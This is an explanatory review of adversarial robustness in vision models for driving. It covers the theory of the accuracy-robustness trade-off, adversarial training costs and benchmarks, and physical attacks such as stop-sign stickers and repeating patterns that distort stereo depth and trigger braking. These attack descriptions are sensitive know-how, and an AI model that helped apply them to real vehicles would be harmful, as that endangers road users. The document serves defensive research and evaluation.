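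This argument holds for any training method, any size of network and any amount of data. The attacker doesn't need a surrogate model, because the same shift works against every classifier that relies on the weak features. But the result depends heavily on p. If p were 0.999, the formula would give a cap above 1 for a classifier with 99% clean accuracy, so it would impose no limit. Robustness conflicts with accuracy only when a developer wants more accuracy than the features that survive the attack can provide. The attack changes each of 10,000 features by only 0.06, but the total change has a Euclidean length of 6, which equals the distance between the centres of the two classes' weak features.

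### Theory from 2026 on both sides

The conflict also appears in less contrived problems. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) studies data in which the probability of a label changes continuously from one input to the next, so that the classes overlap near the boundary. For example, a narrow strip of inputs where label B is slightly more likely may be surrounded by inputs where label A is more likely. Labelling the strip B reduces errors on clean inputs inside it, but it also creates two extra decision boundaries, and an attacker can change the classifier's output for any input close enough to either one. For some strips, using label B therefore improves accuracy on clean inputs but reduces accuracy under attack.

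Zhang and colleagues derived the resulting trade-off curve for fairly irregular data. In one of their examples, with n training examples and an attack radius of 1/√n, requiring the best possible rate for clean accuracy multiplies the excess error under attack by a factor of order n^(1/24). For a million examples that factor is about 1.8, ignoring constants, so the conflict is mild. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified version of the networks behind language models and proves that, except in a special case, adversarial training lowers their clean accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data.

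On the other side, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* that robustness need not move the decision boundary far. If the classifier can take any shape, the most robust boundary lies within a constant times ε of the most accurate one when the most accurate one is smooth, and within a constant times √ε when it has corners. This limits the distance between the boundaries, not the number of extra errors, and the constant typically grows with the number of inputs. The version for finite data requires more than about ε^(−1.5d) examples for d inputs, which is over 10²² for ε = 8/255 and only ten inputs. The theorem therefore shows that a good robust classifier exists under these conditions, but gives little reason to expect training to find it.

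### Features that people don't see

This reasoning applies to photographs only if they contain something like the weak features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that they do. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to the input. Non-robust features are useful, but their correlation disappears or reverses under attack. Ordinary training rewards anything that predicts the label, so models learn both robust and non-robust features.

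To test this, the researchers altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary model assigned it to another class, then relabelled it as that class. A picture of a dog, for example, might still look like a dog but have the label "cat". They trained a new model on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on normal ones. When the new classes were chosen at random, the new model classified 63.3% of the normal test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing.

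A second version of the experiment is more convincing. The new label always depended on the old one, so every dog image, for example, was labeled as a cat. A model that learned what dogs look like would then get normal dogs wrong, but the new model still scored 43.7% on normal images. It must have learned patterns in the tiny alterations that also occur in real images of the new class. Such shared patterns would also explain why attacks transfer between models.

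The experiment shows that non-robust features exist, but not that every adversarial example uses them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the exceptions "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. Fixing such a bug shouldn't reduce accuracy, because it doesn't require giving up a useful feature. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as natural ones, because if they were, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that non-robust features don't make a conflict between accuracy and robustness inevitable. They describe a similar problem in which ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier, while robust training produces one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

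### More training data

Even where an accurate and robust classifier exists, learning it may take more examples than learning one that is only accurate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes that form round, normally distributed clouds in d dimensions. They set the noise so that a single training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. For 99% accuracy against perturbations up to a fixed size, a number of examples proportional to √d is enough. With fewer than a constant times √d / log d, every learning method does little better than guessing under attack. Ignoring the logarithm, quadrupling the number of pixels in an image about doubles the number of examples needed.

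The need for more training examples also depends on the data. In their second model, every input is either −1 or +1, like the nearly black-and-white pixels of handwritten digits. Linear classifiers still need many more examples to become robust, but rounding each input to the nearer of −1 and +1 before classifying it undoes any small change and removes the need for extra examples. Success in defending digit classifiers is therefore weak evidence that classifiers of colour photographs can be defended too.

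Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) proved in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, if the learner has to handle every possible distribution. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite result of Schmidt and colleagues. In the worst case, ordinary learning of linear classifiers already requires a number of examples proportional to d, far more than √d. Schmidt and colleagues chose a distribution on which ordinary learning needs exceptionally few examples, so robust learning can require more.

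The method behind the newer proof is also far from current practice. It trains a robust model on every subset of the training data and takes a majority vote. Even twenty examples have over a million subsets, although a random selection of them might work nearly as well. The guarantee is only relative to the best robust classifier in a chosen family, so it doesn't help if every classifier in that family is fragile.

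### Larger models

Robustness may require a larger model too. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured a model's smoothness by its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in output and the change in input that caused it. They proved that a model that closely fits n noisy training examples with d inputs each has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

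√(n × d / number of parameters),

leaving out constants and logarithms. The MNIST collection of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels. A model with 60,000 parameters could in principle fit them, but its Lipschitz constant would be at least about √784 = 28. Bringing the bound down to 1 takes 60,000 × 784, or about 47 million parameters.

The reason is that smooth functions rarely fit noise. When a function has a large number of inputs, d, and a Lipschitz constant of L, its outputs stay close to their average, and the chance that it matches n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). The number of distinct functions a model can represent grows roughly exponentially with its number of parameters. If it has fewer than about nd/L² parameters, probably none of its functions with Lipschitz constant L will fit the labels.

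The theorem has three assumptions. First, the model's output varies smoothly with its parameters, which are not enormous. Second, the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that smooth functions of them concentrate around their average. Third, the labels contain noise, and the model fits them more closely than it could without fitting some of that noise. A developer might avoid the last condition by stopping training early, as Bubeck and Sellke point out.

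Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to classifiers that output only a label, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removed the limit on parameter size for two-layer networks. The limit is still necessary for deeper networks, because Bubeck and Sellke found three-layer counterexamples with huge weights. They estimated the minimum size for ImageNet at 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. They called this reasoning highly speculative because it relies on a guess about how many dimensions the images effectively have. Exceeding the minimum also doesn't guarantee that a model will be robust.

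### The reply that image classes lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that accuracy and robustness need not conflict in image classification. They measured the distance between training images of different classes as the largest difference in any single colour value. The last column of the table shows half that distance.

| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes | Half the distance |
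|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.11 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.09 |

SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet, contained a few duplicates and very noisy images, which the researchers treated as exceptions.

If all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, an image that an attacker moves by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. A classifier that picks the nearest class is then right on every image, attacked or not. The usual limits on attack size are all below half the measured distance between classes, so Yang and colleagues concluded that the conflict between robustness and accuracy isn't intrinsic to these tasks. The classes in Tsipras and colleagues' problem aren't separated in this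 way, because they follow normal distributions, which have no outer limit and therefore overlap.

The theorem is correct, but the measurements are weaker evidence than they seem, because a finite sample from Tsipras and colleagues' problem would pass the same test. Almost any two examples with thousands of inputs differ a lot in at least one of them. With d = 10,000 and 50,000 training examples, practically every pair from opposite classes would differ by more than 3 in at least one weak feature. That is 50 times the budget of 0.06, yet no classifier for this problem is both very accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not whole distributions, but they still expected high accuracy and robustness on the test sets.

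Yang and colleagues' experiments on training are more persuasive. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network resisted attacks on about 93% of its training images but only 44% of new ones. A gap this large suggests that the network had failed to generalise, which is a different problem from a conflict between accuracy and robustness in the data. On the house numbers, adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised one robust method's clean accuracy from 92.4% to 95.2%. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.7%. Dropout narrowed the accuracy gap much less on CIFAR-10, so the training method explains some of the loss but perhaps not all of it. They also cite a constructed problem in which finding an accurate and robust classifier takes far more computation than finding an accurate one, so better training methods may not always be practical.

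Relaxing the goal is another way to avoid the conflict. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes requiring a model to withstand most perturbations instead of all of them. In Tsipras and colleagues' problem, this would barely reduce accuracy, because random changes of 0.06 nearly cancel out and leave the averaging classifier about 99.9% accurate. This goal is reasonable for dirt or camera noise, but an attacker will look for the perturbations that still fool the model.

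### Applying the theory to road images

These theorems prove that robustness conflicts with accuracy for some data distributions, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states the result in the same limited form. None of the theorems concerns road images, so a developer can't conclude from them that a robust sign detector must be less accurate. Whether the conflict affects a car depends on how well a model can interpret road images from features that an attacker can't change.

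Those features are probably sufficient for a stop sign 15 metres away, since its shape, colour and lettering are clear. On a distant speed limit sign only a few pixels wide, 60 and 80 may differ only in faint shading, and robustness could well reduce accuracy. The distances in the table also don't guarantee robustness to a sticker, which can change individual pixels by more than those distances.

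The theory suggests how to investigate a loss of accuracy after adversarial training. If the detector resists attacks on its training images but not on new ones, more data or better regularisation, such as dropout, may recover some of the loss. If it also fails on the training images, the network may be too small, the training may have gone wrong, or the images may be ambiguous at that budget. Sorting the failures by the size of the sign in the image would help distinguish these cases, because ambiguity should be concentrated among the smallest signs.

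## Benchmark results on the accuracy, time and compute that robust training costs

The theorems don't establish how much accuracy a model must lose on real photographs to become robust. Researchers have measured the loss in existing models, mostly on datasets of small images and mostly with adversarial training, the most widely studied way to make a model robust.

### How adversarial training works

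Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its loss L, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the most damaging allowed version of each image instead. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the goal as

min over θ of the average over all (x, y) of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ],

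where θ stands for the parameters of the model f. For each batch of images, the training program first keeps θ fixed and searches for the δ that raises the loss most. It then keeps those changes fixed and updates θ to lower the loss. Every batch needs a new search, because a change that fooled the model an hour ago may no longer fool it.

Finding the worst δ exactly is infeasible for a large network, so the program approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random change within the budget and repeats the step

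δ ← clip(δ + α × sign(gradient of L)),

where α is the step size and "clip" moves any entry beyond ±ε back to the limit. Bartoldson and colleagues used ten steps with α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255. Suppose one colour value starts 3 of the 255 steps above its original level, and lowering it raises the loss. It moves to 1, −1, −3, −5 and −7, and the program cuts the next move, to −9, back to −8. If the gradient changes sign along the way because the other pixels have changed too, the value turns round. The fast gradient sign method takes only one step and can't correct itself like this.

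Many of the best models use a variant called TRADES, whose loss has two parts:

L(f(x), y) + β × D(f(x), f(x + δ)).

The first part is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the predicted probabilities differ between the unaltered and the attacked image, and the attack searches for the δ that makes D largest. The weight β sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Suppose a two-class model gives "stop sign" a probability of 90% on a clean image and 60% on the attacked one. The first part is then 0.11 and D is 0.23. At β = 5, the value Bartoldson and colleagues used, the second part is 1.13, about ten times the first, so training mainly reduces D. At β = 0, only the ordinary loss remains. A developer who finds that a robust model misses too many ordinary signs can retrain it with a lower β and accept less robustness.

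### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A model trained against one attack may have learned to defeat only that attack, so researchers needed a common test. AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. A third searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth alters square regions of the image and relies on queries to the model instead of gradients, which helps expose models whose gradients are uninformative. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so developers can't make a model look robust by choosing a poor step size. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still calls AutoAttack the standard tool of the reference benchmark.

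The public leaderboard introduced in *RobustBench* (2020) excludes models with gradients that are zero almost everywhere, models that make random choices while predicting, and models that run an optimisation for each prediction. Such defences often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The leaderboard tests models with AutoAttack, which isn't an adaptive attack (one designed with knowledge of the specific defence), so a score is still only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

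### How much clean accuracy robust models lose

RobustBench lists the clean accuracy of each robust model but not what an ordinary model would have achieved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for 186 models. It compares each with several references, including the best published ordinary model, the median one, the best one available in the year the robust model appeared, and one with the same architecture. The table gives averages for two of these references. CIFAR-100 is a separate set of images, the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but divided into 100 classes.

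| Images and budget | Models | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Gap to same architecture (points) | Gap to best ordinary model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | −7.6 | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | −17.5 | −29.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | −8.5 | −17.9 |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | −3.5 | −7.7 |

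In the last row, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of to each colour value. A length of 0.5 spread evenly over 3,072 values allows each to change by only about 2.3 of the 255 steps, so the smaller loss of accuracy there is unsurprising.

The typical ordinary network in the CIFAR-10 comparison gets 96% of unaltered images right. If its robust counterpart loses 7.6 points and gets 88.4% right, the error rate almost triples, from 4% to 11.6%.

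The accuracy gap between a robust model and a standard model of the same architecture is the most useful of these figures, because it excludes the effect of older network designs. But Bunzel found a published accuracy for exactly the same architecture in only 90 cases, and used a related network for another 94 models. With exact matches alone, the average loss is 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

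The figure of 17.5 points for CIFAR-100 is probably too high. Bunzel puts the most robust CIFAR-100 model, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its substitute, which implies that the substitute scores 95.34%. He gives the same accuracy for the substitute network on CIFAR-10, a much easier task, so the comparison seems to use the CIFAR-10 figure by mistake. A similar network, WideResNet-28-10, scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the loss only 5.6 points. The estimate of 14.0 points avoids this problem but is based on just ten models.

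Other features of the comparison may make the loss of accuracy from robust training look smaller than it is. For ImageNet, Bunzel took the ordinary models' accuracies from an older training recipe even where an improved one was available. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models were trained with additional data, while their ordinary counterparts may have had only the standard 50,000 images. Bunzel proposes future work that trains both versions with the same data and recipe, which would isolate the effect of adversarial training.

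The losses are smaller among the leading models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while the best ordinary model has about 99.5% clean accuracy. The most robust ImageNet model has 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy, at half the perturbation budget. Both robust models use a step from *MeanSparse* (2024) that suppresses small deviations of a trained network's internal features from their average. In a test on a much smaller network, an attack designed to account for this step lowered accuracy more than standard PGD did, but the step still clearly improved robustness.

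All the models in VanillaBench date from 2024 or earlier. Newer methods exist, but tests on smaller networks don't show whether they would beat the leading models. For instance, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under the worst of several attacks by about 5 points, with a modest loss of clean accuracy.

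### What more compute can buy

The leading CIFAR-10 models owe much of their robustness to scale. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial images, which they made with image generators because CIFAR-10 has so few of its own. They then fitted curves to the results. With unlimited image quality, the fitted loss has the form

loss = A / N^a + B / D^b + E,

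where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and the other letters are constants. Larger networks and more data shrink the first two terms, but the loss never falls below E.

They used these curves to choose network and dataset sizes, then trained a model that reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. The best earlier robust accuracy was about 71%. Training processed 500 million images, equivalent to 10,000 passes through the original dataset, and took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, warn that such large artificial datasets may inflate robustness scores by blurring the boundary between training and test images.

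The fitted curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, close to the researchers' estimate for people. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors (GPUs) available in 2024. This estimate deserves little trust because it extrapolates to about a billion times the compute of their best model. It also assumes perfect training images and no improvement in methods. The curve is stronger evidence that scaling up 2024 methods gives slow returns than that 90% is a permanent limit.

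Part of the remaining gap comes from attacked images that no longer fit their labels. AutoAttack fooled the best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then classified those attacked images. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four chose its original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid. Some had become too unclear to recognise. In 39% of the 727, the attack had made the image look like a different animal or object, and most of the people made the same mistake as the model.

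A change of 8/255 can therefore alter the right answer, and an adversarial example is meaningful only if the right answer stays the same. Without the 727 images, the best model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. The panel had only three colleagues, and pictures of 32 by 32 pixels are hard to recognise even before they are changed, so the share of invalid images could be quite different for sharp photographs of signs.

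Smaller networks suit cars, which have limited computing power on board. The researchers found that halving the network's size and training it on more images added only about 10% to the training compute. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59%, about a point more than an earlier model with 267 million. A developer can therefore use most of the extra compute for robustness during training and still put a fairly small network in the car.

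### A training budget

Bartoldson and colleagues counted the cost of one training step in forward passes, where one forward pass means running the network once on a batch of images. An ordinary step takes one forward pass and one backward pass, which computes gradients and costs about twice as much, for a total of 3. Adversarial training with ten attack steps and TRADES needs:

- 1 pass for the outputs on the clean images;
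- 20 for the attack, because each of the ten steps takes a forward pass and a cheaper backward pass that skips the parameters;
- 2 for the outputs that TRADES compares;
- 4 for the final backward pass through both sets of images.

The total is 27, or nine times the ordinary cost.

Suppose a company's sign detector takes 1,000 GPU-hours to train. Adversarial training raises that to about 9,000. If the company retrains every quarter to include new recordings, its annual total rises from 4,000 to about 36,000 GPU-hours. On 50 GPUs, each run takes about seven and a half days instead of 20 hours, which delays the fix if the company has to correct a fault in cars already on the road.

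The factor of nine assumes the same network and the same number of training images. If robustness also requires twice the parameters and twice the images, each run takes about four times as much compute, or 36,000 GPU-hours. However, the extra compute for robustness may not grow in proportion to model size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) found, in data on text classifiers, that the compute needed to keep attack success below 10% grew as model size to the power 0.60, so a model ten times larger needed only about four times as much. The budget covers only computation. Collecting recordings, labelling them and testing the finished system may cost far more, and adversarial training doesn't multiply those costs by nine.

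### Cheaper methods and how they fail

The attack accounts for 20 of the 27 passes, so most attempts to save compute shorten it. With a single attack step, training takes 9 passes by the same count, three times as many as ordinary training. Another approach, Free-AT, processes each batch several times in a row and uses each backward pass both to improve the attack and to update the parameters.

Pan and Yao compared more than twenty methods by using each to train a ResNet-18 network for 100 passes through the data, with no additional images. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over three runs. "Averaged weights" means that the final model's parameters are running averages of their values during training.

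| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step attack | 85.4 | 44.3 | 6,954 |
| Multi-step attack, averaged weights | 82.4 | 50.5 | 7,027 |
| Single step (LIET) | 80.7 | 50.0 | 2,605 |
| Single step (FGSM-RS-CS) | 80.5 | 48.6 | 1,824 |
| Single step, random start (FGSM-RS) | 77.7 | 43.1 | 1,902 |
| Reused gradients (Free-AT) | 75.2 | 44.3 | 1,979 |

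The better single-step methods came within about two points of the best multi-step result in 25% to 40% of the training time. Averaging the weights raised robust accuracy by 6 points, more than most of the more sophisticated attacks did, and added almost no training time. Reusing gradients was fast, but clean accuracy was 7 points lower and robust accuracy 6 points lower than with the multi-step method and averaged weights.

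Single-step training can also fail suddenly, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports a run in which accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the data. Over 100 batches during the collapse, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% while robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11%. The network had changed so that the single-step attack used in training no longer moved images in a harmful direction. From then on, the network was in effect training on clean images, but it still resisted the training attack. A developer who monitored only clean accuracy and accuracy under that attack would have thought the model was improving.

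Larger perturbation budgets make catastrophic overfitting more likely. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), basic single-step training at 16/255 produced a model with 74.61% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack. *SORA* (2026) lists random starting points, adjustable step sizes and additional loss terms among the remedies. A random start alone did not prevent collapse at 16/255.

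Pan's remedy uses the running average of the weights, which changes much more slowly than the weights themselves. After each pass through the data, the program measures accuracy under a ten-step attack on held-out images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the program resets the weights to their average. Half of the runs of Pan's method on CIFAR-10 collapsed without this rule, but none of four did with it. Those four averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack after about one hour of training, compared with two hours for multi-step training.

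In one run, raising the threshold from 8 points to 10 delayed the reset by one pass, and the final model scored 7.94% instead of 50.61%. Pan notes that four successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. In another run, the model lost its robustness on the test images even though its accuracy on the held-back images stayed high under the ten-step attack, so the rule would not have triggered a reset.

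Similarly, in Pan and Yao's results, three runs of a method called ELLE averaged 47.2% accuracy under a 50-step attack but only 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce those AutoAttack figures. If so, one model looked fairly robust under the 50-step attack but had almost no robustness to AutoAttack. A developer who uses a low-compute training method therefore needs to run AutoAttack, or something at least as strong, on the exact model that will go into the car.

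A training method that does well on an easy dataset may do poorly on a harder one. The single-step method NuAT scored 50.1% on CIFAR-10, about as well as multi-step training. On CIFAR-100 it scored 14.4%, compared with 26.9% for multi-step training with averaged weights. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it scored 10.2%, compared with 19.8%. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) still lists the resources adversarial training requires as an open problem.

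Instead of training from scratch, a developer can briefly fine-tune an existing model on attacked images, but the model may quickly lose what it learned in its original training. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tested this on two networks that recognise a location from a photograph, a task that can help a car work out where it is. The networks were scored on how often their first match was the right place. After three passes through the data, plain adversarial fine-tuning had lowered their scores on clean images by 9.5 and 6.9 points, while a gentler method had reduced them by 2.2 and 1.4. At its best, the gentler method reached robust scores of 47.3% and 55.3% with a clean loss of under 5 points. Plain fine-tuning exceeded those robust scores only after losing 13 to 14 points on clean images.

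A developer could also start from a published robust model and adapt it to road images. If the adaptation uses only clean images, the loss does not penalize a drop in robustness, so the model may become less robust and its robustness needs to be measured again.

### What robustness has cost on driving tasks

A car's detector has to find objects as well as name them. Researchers usually score detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many objects the detector finds with how many of its detections are correct, averaged over the classes. In mAP50, a common version, a detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true one by at least half.

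In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small YOLO detector on images of stop signs with adversarial patches. Its mAP50 on ordinary photographs fell from 56.2 to 53.9. Patches optimised to work under varying viewing conditions defeated the original detector in 73% of images and the trained one in 19%. Adversarial training did not increase the detector's processing time per image, because it changes only the values of the parameters.

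The protection was much weaker for other objects. The table shows how often digitally added patches succeeded on each object, given as a range across the patches tested.

| Object with a patch | Original detector (%) | Detector trained on stop-sign patches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 38–85 | 9–19 |
| Traffic light | 44–73 | 23–48 |
| Car | 87–91 | 50–61 |
| Person | 59–69 | 65–68 |

The success rate of one patch on people rose from 59% to 65% after the training. A developer who also wants to protect pedestrians, cars and traffic lights would need to train on patches for each, and the loss of 2.3 points doesn't show how large the loss would be then.

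The 19% may also be optimistic, because Wu and colleagues appear to have optimised these patches against the undefended detector. An adaptive attack on the trained one would probably succeed more often. But they used adversarial training as a baseline for their own defence, so they had little reason to get the best out of it. Their defence generates ten varied detectors for each frame and combines the results. It protected people and cars much better, with attack success rates of 9% to 29%, and lowered mAP50 by about as much. Adversarial training adds computation once, in the data centre, whereas this defence adds it in every car. Running all ten detectors continuously cut the speed on an in-car computer from 66.9 to 5.4 frames per second.

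Other detectors show roughly similar losses. *LipSSD* (2026) limits how much small changes in the image can alter a detector's outputs, without adversarial training. One detector built this way scored 74.7 mAP50 on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, compared with 78.7 for the standard version, but it was more robust to every attack in the comparison. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reviews a detector called RobustDet, which beat two adversarially trained detectors on both clean and attacked images but still lost at least 20 points of mAP under attack.

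These losses of 2 to 4 points aren't comparable with the 7.6 points lost on CIFAR-10, because the scales differ. Mean average precision averages over all classes and sizes of object, so a small overall drop could include a large one for distant signs, which the car most needs to detect early. None of these results is broken down by distance.

### Why small-image benchmarks say little about stickers

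The leaderboard attacks change every pixel slightly, whereas a sticker changes a few pixels a lot. A black sticker on a sign's white lettering can change a colour value by nearly all 255 steps, about 32 times the usual limit of 8. Adversarial training at 8/255 never includes changes that large. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested RobustBench models that withstand small changes to every pixel. When the attack could change any 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels by any amount, the models kept little of their accuracy. This attack resembles a sticker more than a faint pattern over the whole image does, although the pixels it changes are scattered.

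The leaderboard scores could also make stickers look more dangerous than they are. The leaderboard attacker sets each colour value exactly, which nobody can do with a printed sticker. A sticker also covers only part of the sign, and the rest still shows the sign's identifying shape and colour. A model with 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 might therefore do better or worse than that against real stickers.

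The tasks also differ. Models tested on CIFAR-10 sort tiny pictures into ten kinds of animal or vehicle, and don't have to find traffic signs among buildings and trees. Wu and colleagues' results are closer to driving conditions, because they trained and tested on patches attached to stop signs. But in most of the tests they added the patches digitally, so those tests didn't include the effects of printing and photographing a patch.

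## Physical tests on cameras, lidar and perception models

The air, the lens and the camera's processing can each weaken a printed pattern before it reaches a perception model. Researchers have therefore tested attacks with real objects and cameras, first on traffic signs and more recently on depth cameras, thermal cameras, whole cars and models that read text.

### What a physical attack has to survive

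*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) listed the main obstacles to a physical attack. Distance and viewing angle change constantly as a car approaches a road sign. Suppose a camera shows a 76 cm stop sign 19 pixels wide at 40 metres and 76 pixels wide at 10 metres. A sticker 5 cm wide covers about one pixel at the longer distance and five at the shorter, so the camera can't record fine detail in the sticker until the car is close. Light, weather and dirt also change the image. Someone with a sticker can alter only the sign, while a digital attack can also alter the background. Printers reproduce some colours badly, and a camera may not register a change in pixel value of a few steps out of 255.

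The camera's image processor then adjusts the picture before any model receives it. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lights, Camera, Attack* that many of these processors are proprietary, which makes their effect on an adversarial pattern hard to predict.

Eykholt and colleagues dealt with these obstacles by making the changes visible. They searched for one pattern that worked across many photographs of a sign, taken at different distances and angles and in different light, and limited it to the sign's surface and to printable colours. One result was a set of black and white stickers that looked like graffiti.

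### Stickers on a stop sign

The group tested its patterns on two classifiers it had trained, so these were white-box attacks. An image counted as a success only if the classifier labeled the altered stop sign as a particular speed limit sign and classified an unaltered stop sign correctly under the same conditions. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Alteration | Classifier | Camera standing still | Camera on a moving car |
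|---|---|---|---|
| Poster of the whole sign with subtle changes | US signs | 100 | 100 |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | US signs | 66.7 | not reported |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | US signs | 100 | 84.8 |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | Mostly German signs | 80 | 87.5 |

The stationary tests used 15 camera positions between 5 and 40 feet (about 12 metres) from the sign. Even the farthest is closer than the 15 metres a car needs to stop from 30 mph. The moving tests started about 250 feet (76 metres) away, ran at up to 20 mph and sampled every tenth frame. They covered the distances that matter for braking, but their percentages combine near and far frames.

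The researchers also cropped each picture to the sign by hand. With partly random crops, the classifiers gave the chosen speed limit only 70% and 60% of the time, but they still mislabeled the sign 90% and 100% of the time.

Critics soon pointed out that a car has to find a sign before it can classify it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) states its conclusion in its title. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes several such reversals in the early literature and concludes that attacks that work digitally often fail in the physical world. Eykholt's group then extended its method to the detector YOLO. The sticker experiments therefore established that a physical pattern can keep working as distance and angle change, but not that it would defeat the software in a car.

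### Repeating patterns and stereo depth

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. An object appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two images, and the shift between them, the disparity, gives the distance:

distance = focal length × gap between the lenses / disparity.

A stereo camera estimates distance from disparity, the shift in an object's position between its two images. With a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 12 cm apart, a disparity of 8.4 pixels means a distance of 10 metres. The software finds the disparity by looking for the part of one image that best matches a given part of the other. If an object has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, a match that is off by one stripe looks almost as good as the right one. For an object 10 metres away, that error would change the disparity to 12.4 or 4.4 pixels and the estimated distance to 6.8 or 19.1 metres.

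Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used simple repeating patterns to control this error, without adversarial machine learning. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they made obstacles seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres nearer. They also tested a second commercial camera, two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that combines stereo images with lidar. They traced the weakness to the way stereo cameras sample pixels and calibrate their images.

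*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) reports that researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of the vehicle seem nearer than it was. In a real-world driving test, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a popular driving framework. In the CARLA simulator, the attack was feasible at speeds up to 40 km/h. Making an obstacle seem farther away could be more dangerous because the car might brake too late, but the braking in the real-world test was a response to an obstacle that seemed too near.

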